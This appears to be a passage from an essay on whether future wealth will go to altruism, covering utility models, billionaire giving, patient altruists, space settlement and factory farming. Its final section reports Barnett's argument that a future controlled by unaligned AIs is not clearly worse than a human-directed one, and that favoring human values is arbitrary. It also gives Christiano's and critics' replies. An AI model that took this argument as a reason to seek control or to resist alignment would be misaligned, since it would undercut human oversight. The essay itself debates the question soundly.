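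Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the long-term future, replied to Barnett that people might satisfy their selfish wants fairly easily once everyone was much richer. Dai asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. Moral aims such as creating more happy lives have no obvious limit, so they would eventually take most of the resources. Dai admitted that this might just be a failure of imagination. Dai was less worried about selfishness than about people reasoning badly about morality, and thought they might waste resources on wars and rivalry.

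Barnett answered that it was very unclear whether anyone could satisfy people's selfish wants. People today are much richer than their ancestors, but they don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. He suspected that his real disagreement with Dai was about how closely the future would resemble the past.

Dai's point holds if each extra dollar people spend on themselves is worth less to them than the last, while each extra dollar they give is worth the same. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, writes this as

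U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is what a person buys for herself and y is what she spends on others. Someone with these preferences would eventually put nearly all her extra wealth into y, even if she cared about others only slightly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whatever they value more of even when they already have a lot, with the slowest drop in value for each addition, but they doubt that this will be altruism. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Another person might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or want more and more shrines to himself. Some people want to outrank others, and if two neighbors each want the larger work of art, no amount of wealth can satisfy both. People could also spend without limit on an ideology that helps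 nobody. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect altruism to get a larger share of resources than it does now, but not necessarily most of them.

### One gift, several forecasts

Suppose Dana has wealth of 100 and gives away 3. In every column of the table below, her benefit from her own spending is logarithmic, so each doubling of that spending adds the same amount of benefit. The columns differ only in how her benefit from giving grows with the gift.

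| Her wealth | Giving is linear | Giving grows with the square root | Giving is logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Gives 3 (3%) | Gives 3 (3%) | Gives 3 (3%) |
| 110 | Gives 13 (12%) | Gives 3.6 (3%) | Gives 3.3 (3%) |
| 1,000 | Gives 903 (90%) | Gives 203 (20%) | Gives 30 (3%) |
| 10,000 | Gives 9,903 (99%) | Gives 5,752 (58%) | Gives 300 (3%) |

Dana's case is like that of the two people who each gave $1,000 of their $50,000. If her giving is linear, she keeps a fixed amount, here 97, and gives away the rest, whereas if it is logarithmic, she always gives the same share.

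Barnett's 3.1 percent corresponds to the top row, where all three columns are the same, so it fits both his forecast and Dai's. To tell the two forecasts apart, we have to see what the same person does with extra wealth. If Dana's wealth rises by 10 percent, her giving more than quadruples in the first column and rises by only 10 percent in the last.

Lottery winners would be a good group to study. Researchers could compare them for twenty years with people who entered the same lotteries and lost, and include what both groups left in their wills. We should believe the first column if winners gave nearly the whole prize to strangers, and the last column if they gave about 3 percent of it. The prizes would need to vary widely in size, because the middle column is hard to distinguish from the last until people are several times richer.

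Americans steadily give 2 percent of their income, which rules out the simplest linear version for most of them. Under that version they would have given away every extra dollar, and a doubling of income would have raised their giving to 51 percent.

But a stronger concern for others might appear only at levels of wealth that almost nobody has reached. Suppose Dana gets a logarithmic benefit from giving and also a linear one, which is so weak that she would prefer giving to keeping more only once she had about 100,000 for herself. She gives 3 percent of her wealth when she has 100, 3.3 percent when she has 10,000, and 99 percent when she has 10 million. Researchers who watched her wealth grow from 100 to 10,000 would see almost no change in the share she gives, and might reasonably conclude that wealth doesn't affect her generosity.

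New things to buy could instead reduce giving. Suppose Dana's giving is linear, as in the first column, but by the time she has 10,000, companies are selling extra centuries of happy life. If a unit spent on extra life is always worth twice as much to her as a unit given away, she'll spend about 50 on ordinary things and 9,950 on living longer, and give nothing away. She gave 3 percent when she was poor partly because nothing on sale then was worth more to her than giving that money away.

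Billionaires' giving is the closest thing to a test of what people do with very great wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5 percent return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so their giving would be 6 percent of their earnings. That is more than the 3.1 percent for American households but far less than 99 percent. However, billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, and charity makes up 20 to 50 percent of their spending, according to a guess in a footnote to MacAskill's collected series. They could eventually leave the invested money to a foundation or to their children. People who become billionaires may also differ from everyone else in how much they care about others, so their giving is an uncertain guide to what Dana would do with the same fortune.

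### Would AI advisers change what people want?

AI might also make moral reflection much easier. Most people won't spend a month reading about chickens, but an AI could do the reading and explain what conclusions it supports. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each person might be able to run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years from different starting points.

They doubt that most people would act on the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Or suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after enough reflection, you could no longer justify favoring your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Idealized judgments could become free to consult and still have no more effect on conduct than the ethics professors' views on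 charity did.

### How much could a minority do?

Even if most people remain selfish, those who care about the distant future may come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. Paul Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that patient people save and invest while others spend, so over a thousand years they should gain most of the influence. Suppose altruists start with 1 percent of the world's wealth and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 4 percent. They will own half of all wealth after about 480 years.

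Most of what people buy serves near-term wants, which Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks will eventually have little influence. Once those wants are set aside, he expects humanity's collective preferences about the future to look much like its stated moral attitudes. If he is right, Dana's answer to the pollster is a better guide to the far future than her grocery purchases. He also thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even with 1 percent of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to bring large numbers of happy people into existence.

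I am not sure stated attitudes deserve this much trust. People give up nothing when they say what they want for the year 3000, so they may exaggerate, as they do when asked about hypothetical donations. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that patient people needn't be kind, since someone can save for centuries to live longer or to spread a mistaken ideology. And if people make the most important decisions soon after advanced AI arrives, patient altruists won't have had time to build up much wealth. Those in the example would own only 1.6 percent of the wealth after fifty years. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, adds that people with good values could have great influence and still fail to make the future go well.

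Carl Shulman, another writer on the far future, considered whether decent people would lose a race to settle space. He imagined two neighboring civilizations. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Their self-copying spacecraft would need extra instructions, which Shulman thought might slow them by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. That delay would eventually matter if both could keep expanding forever, but because space itself is expanding, they can reach only a limited number of galaxies.

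Shulman's argument gives some reason to think that competition won't force people to abandon their values, but it doesn't show which values they will have. Carrying the instructions takes almost no resources. Once the spacecraft arrive, however, an owner who fills a star system with happy strangers can't use it for anything else, and someone who wants to accumulate galaxies would still have to give up just as much.

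A minority might still get a lot of what it wants through trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first group could keep our galaxy and let the second have the others. If protecting AIs from suffering cost 1 percent of the world's wealth, donations totaling 3 percent could also cover it three times over, provided the donors chose to spend them on AIs.

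Trade would be harder if many people wanted ever more galaxies for themselves. Extortion is also a risk. Someone who knows that others will pay to prevent cruelty could threaten it, and might sometimes carry out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a small amount of extortion could destroy much of the future's value.

### Do people want anyone to suffer?

Some optimists argue that people rarely want suffering for its own sake, and mostly cause it to save money or effort. If so, suffering should decline as technology provides easier ways of getting the same things. Cars and trucks replaced working horses and mules, and people did not keep the animals just to mistreat them. Robots might one day replace enslaved workers on cocoa farms. A few shoppers already pay extra to avoid chocolate made with slavery, and no similar group pays extra to get it.

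Meat is a difficult case for this argument. Farmers caged hens without wanting them to suffer, but twentieth-century technology made the easiest way to farm crueler. Chickens once had to spend some time outdoors to get vitamin D. When manufacturers learned to make vitamins, farmers could keep chickens inside all their lives, and antibiotics allowed them to pack the birds so closely that each has about 67 square inches, roughly two thirds of a sheet of paper. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, they accounted for the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals.

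Engines helped mules by replacing them, but cages and antibiotics made animals cheaper to use, so people used more of them. Cultivated meat would be more like the engine. If it becomes cheap and good, I expect it to spare many animals even if people care no more about them than they do now.

But people may want meat to come from animals, as the burger surveys and the bans on cultivated meat suggest. Few of those shoppers and legislators want cattle to suffer, but a taste for real beef or a wish to preserve ranching can keep slaughter going.

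AI could create similar cases. Someone who wants to play a hero in a realistic fantasy world might get the best game if the other characters were conscious and really frightened. Pain might also be an easy way to motivate an AI. And a few people do enjoy cruelty. Even if only one in a million did, that would be about 8,000 people today, and each could be rich enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

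If two products are otherwise the same to the buyer, many people will prefer the kinder one and hardly anyone will prefer the crueler one. This asymmetry is still a reason for some hope. How much it helps depends on how often people will face such an easy choice, which we can't learn from their motives.

### Humans or AIs in charge

If humans might use their wealth this badly, it may matter less whether humans or AIs direct the future. Barnett made a version of this argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He argued that for a utilitarian who wants as many happy beings as possible, a future run by AIs that don't share human preferences is not clearly worse than one run by humans. Few humans are trying to create happy beings, and when they do create conscious creatures, it is most often to use them for something else, such as meat. The AIs might be conscious themselves,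 and because they would learn from human writing, they might pick up human moral ideas and possibly act on them more than humans do.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says alignment is still clearly good for people alive now and for anyone who wants the human species to survive. But he also says that favoring human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

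The evidence about meat and charity concerns only the human half of this comparison. Suppose someone lowers her estimate of the chance that a human-directed future goes well from 80 percent to 60 percent because of the attitude-behavior gap. She still doesn't know whether the chance for an AI-directed future is 70 percent or 5 percent. The gap might be evidence about AI if AIs copied human conduct, but Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

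A good starting point for the other half is an essay Christiano wrote in 2018 about which AIs would make good successors to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI. He responds to people who feel that we should welcome whatever our AI descendants choose to do, as parents might with their children. He says AIs could just as well resemble corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He roughly guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25 percent of the value lost by failing at alignment, but thought further reflection might move that figure to zero or above 90 percent.

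Later writers have disagreed about what a good outcome would be. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognizably human with those who think the best futures would have very different values and perhaps very different inhabitants. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Some of Barnett's critics replied that we know some humans want to fill the universe with happy lives, but we don't know what unaligned AIs would want.

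Christiano still preferred aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because humans who stay in control can take their time and hand over power later if they decide they should. The attitude-behavior gap weakens this argument a little, because keeping a choice open is less valuable if people may decide they ought to change course but not do it.
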